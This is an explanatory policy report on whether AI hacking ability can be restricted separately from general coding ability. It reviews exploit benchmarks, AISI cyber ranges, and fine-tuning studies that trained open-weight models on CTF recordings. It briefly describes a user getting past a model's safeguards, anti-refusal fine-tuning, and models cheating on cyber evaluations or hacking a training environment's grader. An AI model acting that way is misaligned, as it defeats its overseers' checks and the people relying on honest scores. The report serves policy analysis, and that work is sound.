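# Limiting AI cyber capability when it emerges from general coding ability

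## The problem and the four proposed restrictions

AI cyber capability is the ability of an AI system to find, exploit, or fix weaknesses in computer systems. Much of it now comes with general-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks, including writing software. Limiting only the part that helps attackers is difficult, as an ordinary maintenance job shows.

Suppose a company asks a model to read the source code of its photo-upload service and repair any vulnerabilities, which are flaws that weaken the software's security. The model has to find the flaws before it can repair them. It might find a function that uses the size stated in a picture file without checking the real size. To confirm that this is a vulnerability, the model sends the service a malformed picture, and the service crashes. The model then rewrites the function and runs the test again. The company now has a repaired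 service, but it also has a description of the flaw and a file that triggers it, both of which could be used against anyone still running the old code.

Breaking into a system takes more work than crashing it. An exploit is code or input that makes use of a vulnerability, and a sophisticated one can take people days or weeks to write, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Some flaws never lead to a working exploit. A limit could therefore, in principle, allow AI to find vulnerabilities but not to exploit them. But fixing a flaw helps to narrow the gap between finding and exploiting it. Once a developer publishes a patch and discloses the flaw, attackers can target every system that has not installed the patch, and the brief notes that many hospitals and utilities take months or longer to do so.

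The repair request comes from a real dispute. In June 2026, a US order cut off access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the order was issued because somebody had bypassed a model's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read a specific codebase and fix the flaws. The government's letter gave no details, so this is only Anthropic's account. Anthropic added that defenders use this level of capability every day.

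### Why a limit on hacking can become a limit on coding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large AI developers, says that the skill that lets an attacker identify a vulnerability also lets a defender patch it. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues, developers also have good commercial reasons, unrelated to security, to improve coding, and the ability to understand and write code carries over to finding and exploiting flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic never explicitly trained that model for its security skills, which followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and whether the pattern holds more widely needs testing.

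To impose a general cap, a regulator could set a maximum score on hacking tests and forbid any training that takes a model past it. If hacking and coding ability rise together, a developer will reach that limit just by improving a model's coding, and will then have to stop. The regulator could instead require models to refuse dangerous requests. But the owner of the photo service and an attacker with a copy of its code can type the same request, so a model that refuses the attacker would also refuse the owner. A third option is to remove all knowledge of vulnerabilities from models, but a model that cannot recognise a flaw may well write more of them.

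Some offensive skills overlap less with ordinary programming. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, pairs each offensive capability with a defensive counterpart. It pairs getting into a system with secure software development, which requires programmers to understand how attackers get in. It pairs staying hidden after a break-in with threat detection. The photo company has no use for code that hides from its own monitoring, except to test that monitoring. A restriction on skills for staying hidden could therefore probably go further than one on finding flaws before it interfered with ordinary programming.

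A general cap on coding ability would make AI less useful to both software developers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes coding assistants as widely adopted and cites studies in which developers finished certain tasks 20–30% faster with them. Defenders could lose cheaper penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's network with permission to find the holes. IAPS describes such tests as prohibitively expensive for many organisations and says automation could make them affordable. Automation could also help open-source maintainers, most of whom cannot afford to search their own code for flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders who avoid studying AI offence will be unprepared for adversaries who study it anyway, though it recommends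 keeping that research in secure, well-governed environments.

A cap does have one advantage. It can be enforced without distinguishing attack from defence, whereas every narrower restriction requires someone to decide where one ends and the other begins.

### How a model comes to act in a network

Where a restriction could apply depends on how a model gets from raw data to a running attack or repair. Developers first collect and clean an enormous number of examples from across the internet, including program code. The model then learns the patterns in that material during pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It learns what working code looks like, and also a good deal about broken code, because programmers discuss their bugs in public.

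Developers then train this base model further to prepare it for use. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples from a field. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. This method suits programming because a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on the repaired photo service. A computer can also check whether a break-in succeeded. An offensive training environment is a simulated system in which a model practises attacks and automatically receives a reward for each one that succeeds.

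A newly trained language model only produces text. It acts through a scaffold (many researchers say "harness"), the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop to work in. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Carlini and colleagues describe a very simple scaffold consisting of a sealed-off container holding a project's source code, a standard coding assistant, and one paragraph of instructions. An agent is a model and its scaffold working through many steps towards a goal with little human input.

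Deployment determines what the agent can access and who can monitor it. An agent in a sealed container can't harm anyone, but the same agent could do harm if it had a network connection and a stolen password. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access, which lets them monitor its use and cut off a customer. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's oversight. The developer cannot recall a model after releasing it this way.

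### Where the four restrictions apply

The four proposals leave general training in code alone and act on something narrower at another point in the chain.

| What the rule restricts | Stage | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-specialised fine-tunes | Further training | Model developers; anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model; companies that host fine-tuning for customers |
| Offensive scaffolds and tool integrations | Assembly of the system | Tool builders, including security firms and open-source projects |
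| Exploit data and offensive training environments | Data collection and further training | Data suppliers; builders of environments; the developers who use them |
| Deployment of autonomous agents | Deployment | Developers that sell access; cloud providers; operators, including states |

This narrowness makes all four restrictions appealing, but it is also the obvious worry about them, because they leave the model with whatever hacking skill comes with general coding ability.

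A cyber-specialised fine-tune is a general-purpose model with further training on security tasks, either to raise its skill or to make it refuse fewer security requests. A regulator can easily find the handful of companies that build leading models, but fine-tuners are harder to find because they can work on a small scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under guidance the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than roughly a third of the computing power that went into the original training. A security fine-tune would normally use far less, so those duties would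 not apply.

A rule about computing power does not cover someone who builds a harness, because they train nothing. Riegler and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's categories of provider, deployer, distributor and importer have no clear place for the builder, who may use the harness in-house and never put it on any market. They want the builder to be required to assess what the whole system can do. This duty would apply to evaluators, integrators and others who report or rely on capability figures. Riegler and colleagues do not expect attackers to comply, and they concede that anyone with the expertise can write a harness and share it.

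Regulation of software tools for attack predates language models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) traces the debate over such tools to the 1990s. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to its scope, and a 2021 EU regulation also treats it as a controlled item. The term covers software designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections on a device to extract data or alter how the device operates. It is far from obvious whether a scaffold counts. The tool that fed a malformed picture to the photo service, for example, was a testing tool at the time.

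Exploit data means working exploits, written explanations of them, and records of successful attacks. Developers already filter pre-training data, sometimes to remove dangerous knowledge, so a rule on exploit data would extend an existing practice. Training environments are harder to restrict because the same environments can be used for testing. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the player breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, uses both CTFs and multi-step attack simulations as tests. A CTF test becomes a training environment if the model is rewarded for retrieving the string, so a rule would have to either exempt evaluators or cover them too. It would also affect governments that produce training data. IAPS relays experts'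 warning that Chinese ranges for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure could generate such data.

Restrictions on deployment govern who may run an agent, against what, and under whose supervision. One form is trusted access, which gives stronger cyber functions only to users with verified identities and purposes. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that verification is hard because people can fabricate credentials, change employers, or be insider threats themselves. Another form is human control, which requires that a person authorises, supervises or can stop specified actions of an autonomous system. The developer can enforce both when the model runs on its own servers. It cannot enforce them on copies of an open-weight model that others run, and the cloud provider renting out the machines may be the only company that can see anything of how such a copy is used. A military or intelligence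 agency running its own copy on its own hardware answers only to its own government.

### Five questions, and the evidence each one needs

Five questions decide whether any of these restrictions is worth having:

- Does it reduce harmful capability?
- What does it cost defenders?
- Can a rule define the thing it restricts?
- Could rival states agree to it?
- Could anyone monitor compliance?

Harm here means uplift, which is what an AI system adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. Forbidding a fine-tune achieves little if a free program does the same job. The natural first step in measuring uplift is to test the model's skill, but the Frontier Model Forum lists several ways these tests can overstate it: the model may have seen the solution to a capture-the-flag puzzle during training, evaluators tell it exactly what to look for, and a cyber range may have nobody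 defending it. Tests can also understate skill, which matters just as much. A developer's test shows only what the developer managed to draw out, and Riegler and colleagues stress that an outsider with a better harness can get more. They treat offensive capability as a property of the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. If that is right, a regulator cannot tell from one score which of the four restrictions would be effective.

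Researchers can isolate the effect of each component by changing one at a time, testing the same model with and without security training, with and without exploit data, or under several scaffolds. Controlled trials compare how well people do with AI help and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Incident reports provide a check from outside the laboratory, but they cover only intrusions that somebody noticed and chose to describe.

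Measuring how much a restriction hinders defenders means using the same experiments to check whether models get worse at repairs, since the training or data it removes may also have helped with those. It also requires records of how access controls work in daily use. Anthropic said in its June statement that its safeguards were strong enough that many users complained they were overly broad, and hacking tests don't measure that kind of hindrance.

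Judging whether a definition will hold means reading the wording of existing rules and seeing whom they caught when officials applied them, because no experiment can test this. For agreement between rivals, the evidence comes from diplomatic history, and the nearest parallel is discouraging. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding limits. Monitoring depends on verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, and verification depends on what an outsider could physically observe. An outsider could look for the heavy power use of a training run in a large data centre, but a scaffold is harder to observe because it can be a few hundred lines of text on a laptop.

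Governments will probably have to decide before any of this evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may adopt measures that fail or do harm, and those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. The dilemma is sharper for restrictions on open-weight releases than for access rules, because a government can drop an access rule that turns out to be useless but cannot recall a model once its weights are public.

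## Capability tests: does hacking skill come with coding skill?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then, had found many vulnerabilities but almost never turned one into a working exploit by itself, whereas Mythos Preview often did. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy rather than explicit training, and say the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities.

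The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested much the same. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the model performed about as well as Mythos Preview. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI found Mythos Preview's skills to be a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* is more careful, reporting only that AISI said further increases could follow quickly if the skill is a by-product. This conditional claim is easier to defend because AISI tests finished models from outside, and such tests don't reveal what the developer trained them on.

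### The case for targeted training

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, has a different explanation. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model that a developer seriously trained, through reinforcement learning, to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. He considers hacking almost perfect for this method, because judging whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, and there is a vast supply of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had most of the equipment. It had built sealed-off machines and tools for training models on programming tasks, and it could have converted the hacking tests from its own safety assessments into training environments.

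His evidence is that Mythos Preview's scores improved enormously on hacking, substantially on programming, and less on most other things. He argues that more pre-training tends to make a model somewhat better at everything, so a sharp jump in one field usually means the developer trained for it. He says this happened with olympiad mathematics and with programming in 2025.

Beren calls all this highly speculative and says he has no inside information. He does not address Anthropic's statement, published four days earlier, that it did no explicit training of this kind. The two accounts conflict unless "explicitly" is read narrowly. Anthropic might have included some security exercises in a broad programming mix without aiming at hacking skill. A developer can also reward hacking by accident, if a model breaks into the part of a training environment that holds the answers and the automatic grader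 accepts the result.

Beren also expects hacking to depend on coding. A model learns from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and he thinks programming skill got the models to their first successful attacks. But he disputes that coding alone would have taken Mythos Preview as far as it got.

### What the answer means for a restriction

A government ban on offensive training environments would achieve its purpose if Beren is right, because a developer that complied would end up with a model that programs well but writes exploits badly. But if Carlini and colleagues are right, the next model would still learn to write exploits from its ordinary programming work, and only a limit on programming ability would prevent that.

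Even if Beren is right, a ban on targeted training might work for only a matter of months unless it also covered the developers of open-weight models. He thinks the scarce ingredients are the training environments, the worked examples that get a model started, and the machines to run it all safely, and none of these needs enormous computing power. He expected other laboratories and open-source developers to rebuild them, and thought existing open-weight models could probably reach a similar level within a year. AISI has since found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. This fits his forecast but doesn't show how the open models reached that level.

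### What the tests measure

CyberGym contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, much like the malformed picture that crashed the photo service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model succeeded on 83% of the tasks with one try each, against 67% for Opus 4.6. This gain is solid but not dramatic, and it doesn't show whether anyone could use those flaws to break in.

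Exploit tests show a far larger gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that university researchers built in the weeks after the announcement. In ExploitGym, the model gets one of 898 flaws, already patched in current software, along with an input that triggers it, and has two hours to run unauthorised code on the target. The standard version turns off the usual security defences. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and keeps an important defence on. It divides the work into 16 checkable capabilities and gives credit for partial progress. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the defence.

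Such counts can exaggerate a real improvement, as Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser shows. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But Anthropic found that nearly every successful run used the same two bugs, and the test left out the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Altogether, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

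AISI tests whether a model can combine such skills. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 was the second. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better, according to The Decoder. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

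| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Described flaws triggered, one try each | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| ExploitGym | Exploits of the intended flaw, out of 898 | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitBench | Flaws used to run any code the attacker likes, out of 41 | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |
| The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | AISI |

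Some of these figures understate what the models did. ExploitGym's builders estimate that 60–70% of its flaws can be exploited, so Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of those. On the AISI range, its results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes.

Other flaws probably make the models look like better attackers than they are. The range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has gained access. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached its result before trusting the score. The software around a model can also change its score. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both exploit benchmarks itself,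 although ExploitBench's developers checked the results.

### How unusual was the jump?

Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure exploit writing, and only one is explicitly about defence. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is much less certain than Mythos Preview's lead over the trend.

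Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding vulnerabilities. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given the model to selected partners. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview stands out more for writing exploits and for judging which flaws are real and serious.

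This matters for the dispute about training because a skill that earlier coding models already had probably came with coding ability. Exploit writing is the skill that needs explaining, since Mythos Preview improved at it so much so quickly.

AISI's measurements of autonomous hacking also show progress speeding up. The institute estimates how long tasks would take a human expert, then works out the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI used 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI thought this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though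 AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark a new, faster trend. AISI has also found that raising the token limit changes how fast the best models seem to improve.

### Why rising scores cannot settle it

An outsider can't tell from rising coding and hacking scores whether a developer trained its models to hack. If one developer gives each new model more programming exercises and hacking improves as a result, and another adds hacking exercises too, a plot of their scores will look much the same. GPT-5.5's strength at hacking doesn't help distinguish the two cases. It could mean that hacking skill follows from coding at any company, or that OpenAI and Anthropic both trained for it.

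A regression would be somewhat more informative. It could predict many models' cyber scores from their general capability scores and identify the models that hack better than predicted. The seven-month lead that Epoch AI reported for Mythos Preview is relative to a trend over time, so it doesn't show whether the model hacks better than its general capability would predict. By Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview was also ahead of the trend in general capability, so at least part of its lead in hacking is what one would expect from a model that was unusually strong all round.

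But a model can hack much better than its general ability predicts without having had special training. Writing an exploit takes many steps, and failing at one of them can ruin the attempt. Suppose an exploit needs 20 steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 80%, the model completes 0.8²⁰ of its attempts, or about 1%. Raising it to 95% raises the completion rate to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In real attacks an agent can notice a mistake and try again, but the AISI range shows a similar effect on a small scale. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of completed steps rose from 16 to 22, while complete takeovers rose from none to three in ten. General progress can therefore produce a lopsided jump too, which weakens Beren's argument from the lopsided scores.

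A detail in Epoch AI's review gives Beren some support. Evaluators tested two versions of Mythos Preview: an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5. AISI's first report seems to describe the early version too. In that report, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, which simulates industrial equipment, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts. Both versions presumably share the same pre-training, so a good part of the gain must have come late in training, which is when Beren thinks it happened. That later training could still have consisted of ordinary programming tasks.

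### A model kept away from cyber training

Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, provided more useful evidence in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. According to ITPro, Anthropic had gone further with Opus 4.7 and tried to reduce its cyber skill during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that any cyber skill the model has likely reflects general gains.

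Opus 5 allows two comparisons that the earlier models did not. The first is with Opus 4.8. Neither model had cyber training, so the difference between them should show the effect of general progress. The second is with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are about equally good at programming. The coding scores for Mythos 5 come from Fable 5, which is the same model with safeguards that hand cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

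| Models compared | Coding | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 | Substantial gains on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software (Beren) | 157 exploits against 15 on ExploitGym (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Opus 5 against Opus 4.8 | More than double the score on Frontier-Bench (Anthropic) | Better overall, including at finding flaws (Anthropic) |
| Opus 5 against Mythos 5 | Within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench (Anthropic) | About equal at finding flaws, far behind at exploiting them (Anthropic) |

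The finding and exploiting results in the last row come from a single test, in which models search open-source projects for flaws and then try to exploit them. Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time and Mythos 5 80% of the time, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Opus 5 nearly closed this gap without any cyber training. So the ability to find flaws seems to come with coding skill, and a ban on cyber training would do little to limit it.

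Exploit writing looks different, because Opus 5 programs about as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at turning flaws into working attacks. This is roughly what Beren's account predicts. Anthropic's wording also suggests that the account is right, since the company probably wouldn't announce that it had avoided training two models on cyber tasks if it never trained others on them. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview had such training, and Anthropic says it didn't explicitly give the model any.

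The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that the missing cyber training explains part of the gap but suspects that model size is also key, because a bigger model may gain more on the hardest, most complex tasks than on everyday ones. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which would fit a smaller model, although price is a rough guide to size. If thezvi is right, a later model the size of Mythos 5 could write exploits just as well without any cyber training.

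Anthropic says it trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models. If any of those models had practised hacking, Opus 5 might have picked up some of their skill, and the results would then exaggerate how much hacking skill comes from general progress. This evidence also depends on Anthropic's description of its own training, which no outsider has publicly confirmed.

Still, the Opus 5 results are better evidence than rising scores, because they involve a known difference in training. They suggest that restricting cyber training would have little effect on a model's ability to find flaws but could limit its ability to write exploits, at least for a while.

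### What would settle it

Developers could answer much of this from their own records. Most usefully, they could disclose the share of reinforcement learning tasks in which a model earned its reward by breaking into something, including tasks that had some other purpose and cases where cheating was accidentally rewarded. Scores from before and after each stage of training on finding flaws, exploiting them and ordinary programming would show when each skill appeared. If exploit writing improved sharply during a stage made up only of programming tasks, that would be strong evidence against Beren's explanation.

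Companies will resist publishing such details because rivals could copy them, but they could share them privately. When Anthropic declined to publicly describe the research advances behind Mythos Preview, it gave external reviewers additional detail. A government institute could inspect training records on the same terms and publish only its conclusion.

An experiment would be even more convincing. A developer could train two copies of the same checkpoint with equal computing power, one on programming tasks alone and the other on a mix of programming and exploit tasks. Restricting offensive training would achieve little if the programming-only copy became nearly as good at exploits, but the case for it would be strong if that copy fell far behind at exploits while programming and repairing software just as well. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would test thezvi's suspicion about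 size. Outsiders could run a smaller version of the experiment with open-weight models, though a result from a weak model might not hold for one that is already good enough at programming to succeed at its first few exploits.

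## Fine-tuning experiments: what specialised cyber training adds

Several published studies come close to that experiment. Researchers take a finished model, train it further on security tasks, and compare it with the original. The difference in capability is roughly what a ban on cyber-specialised fine-tunes would prevent.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of fine-tuning that an attacker might want: anti-refusal training, which makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and capability training, which makes it better at the work. The researchers, who were at OpenAI, tried both on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that the company was preparing to release.

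Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests soon eliminated almost all its refusals, while its scores on a test of graduate-level science held up. This didn't improve its hacking scores, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. In biology, by contrast, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a web browser.

A ban on anti-refusal fine-tunes would therefore matter most for models that refuse a lot of security work. It would also come late for open-weight models, since people have already published "uncensored" copies of many of them.

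### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from recorded attempts at a task. Each recording, called a trajectory, contains the agent's reasoning, the commands it typed and what the computer returned. Researchers usually keep only the successful recordings and train the model to produce the same steps. The recordings can come from a stronger model, known as the teacher, or from the model's own attempts.

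Reinforcement learning needs only a program that can score the result, not recordings. *Minerva* (2026) describes using it for the defensive task of labelling attack reports with standard categories. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm compares each score with the others.

Suppose a model attempts a puzzle eight times and succeeds twice, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below it. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. This is why Beren thought programming skill had to come first. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model on a teacher's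 successful attempts.

### OpenAI's worst case

Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing could make gpt-oss. They trained it with OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, mostly from high-school and university competitions. The model had a terminal with penetration-testing tools and a web browser that blocked pages containing solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level puzzles and five small cyber ranges for the final tests.

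The training made little difference. The model's score on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. No model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints. Training on recordings from a precursor of o3 didn't help, and no other method added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

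Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early. It had already been trained extensively for general agent work, so the researchers weren't surprised that a few hundred security puzzles added so little. This supports the view that limits in general ability were holding the model back, at least at the level open-weight models had reached in 2025.

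The null result has some weaknesses. The training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the scaffolds were basic. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it helped to clear the model for release. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed this testing and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Still, few attackers could have trained the model better than OpenAI did.

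### Larger gains from recorded solutions

Other researchers got much more out of fine-tuning. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, trained models on puzzles without working copies of them. They collected 6,188 of competitors' write-ups of their solutions. One language model then played the competitor while another imitated the computer, making up plausible output for each command. The second model could see the write-up and give the first a hint when it got stuck. This produced 9,464 usable recordings of simulated attempts.

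The researchers used these to fine-tune Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. It solved 71 of 323 test puzzles (22.0%) before training and 108 (33.4%) afterwards. Its success rate rose from 65.9% to 82.4% on high-school puzzles and from 4.7% to 13.5% on university puzzles, which remained hard.

The same team then built real environments. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) set up 658 working puzzles in sealed containers and had two open-weight models attempt them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 486 recordings of successful attempts, and it reached 31.9%. This was almost the same gain as before with about a twentieth of the data, presumably because a real computer had confirmed that each solution worked.

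Part of the reason Qwen3 gained much more than gpt-oss is probably that it had more to learn about acting as an agent. Zhuo and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models were better at reading messy output and less likely to get stuck, which would help with almost any long task. In an extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to repair software solved nothing at first because it couldn't follow the instructions. After the *Cyber-Zero* training, it solved 46.2% of the high-school puzzles, and much of that gain can't be new knowledge of hacking.

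That software-repair model and its 32-billion-parameter version are also evidence about whether hacking skill comes with coding skill. The larger one solved 12.7% of the puzzles, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills don't transfer to security. But they also attribute the smaller model's failure to severe overfitting, so their result may reflect the harm done by very narrow training. Claude Opus 5, which became good at finding flaws without cyber training, is better evidence about a model with broad coding ability.

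### Training on the model's own successes

A model can also improve without a teacher, by training on its own successful attempts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B-Coder attempt 54 high-school puzzles and collected 33 recordings of successful attempts. Five training passes through these recordings made the model better at 36 puzzles it hadn't practised on. After ten passes, its solutions varied less, so extra attempts helped less.

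The study's headline result was a gain of more than 40% for under $36 of computing. The largest gain came from a loop in which the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure and tried again, rather than from fine-tuning. The baseline was the 58% of puzzles that the agent solved in a single attempt, so the comparison also counts the benefit of retrying, which an attacker may not be able to do on a live system. Wei and colleagues found fine-tuning relatively expensive for a small budget, and a ban on it would leave the cheaper methods available.

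### What the 2026 studies add

Newer studies use larger models and real software. *CyberFactory* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, to produce OpenAegis. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a described flaw, the success rate almost doubled, from 29.6% to 58.1%, with one attempt of up to an hour per task. For comparison, the study gave another model, GLM-5.2, a written guide to analysing vulnerabilities but no extra training. The guide changed how GLM-5.2 worked, but its score rose only from 43.3% to 46.5%. GLM-5.2 had 15 minutes per attempt instead of an hour.

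This result suggests that fine-tuning can help more than just small or clumsy models. The type of training may explain the contrast with gpt-oss. *CyberFactory* trained its model on real-world cases and tested it on real vulnerabilities, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss on easier puzzles and tested it on harder ones. Some of OpenAegis's gain could therefore come from familiarity with this kind of task.

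*CyberForge* (2026) fine-tuned smaller models, including Gemma 4 12B, on recordings made by GPT-5.4-mini. Gemma 4 12B's score on SEC-bench, a test based on C and C++ software, rose from 8.7% to 16.7%. The untuned Gemma 4 31B scored 58.0%, so using a larger general model helped far more than specialising a small one. But on PatchEval, a test of repairing flaws in other programming languages, the fine-tuned 12B model caught up with the untuned 31B model.

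| Base model | Further training | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Reinforcement learning on 264 puzzles | Professional puzzles | – | Slight rise, within the margin of error | Wallace and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated recordings | 323 puzzles | 22.0% | 33.4% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 486 verified recordings | The same 323 puzzles | 22.0% | 31.9% | Zhuo and colleagues |
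| Qwen 3.5 397B | Recordings from real-world cases | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% | *CyberFactory* |
| Gemma 4 12B | Recordings from GPT-5.4-mini | SEC-bench | 8.7% | 16.7% | *CyberForge* |
| Gemma 4 12B | The same recordings | PatchEval (strict score) | 3.9% | 12.8% | *CyberForge* |

These tests mostly measure puzzle-solving and the ability to trigger or repair known flaws, and none comes close to a full attack on a defended system. They largely omit the skill on which Mythos Preview stood out, writing exploits that get past modern defences. The fine-tuning studies therefore can't show whether a specialised open-weight model could match Mythos Preview at that skill.

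### Does the next general model catch up?

Banning cyber fine-tuning would achieve little if the next general-purpose model performed just as well without it. Published scores allow only rough comparisons, because no study has tested a specialised model and its general-purpose successors under the same conditions.

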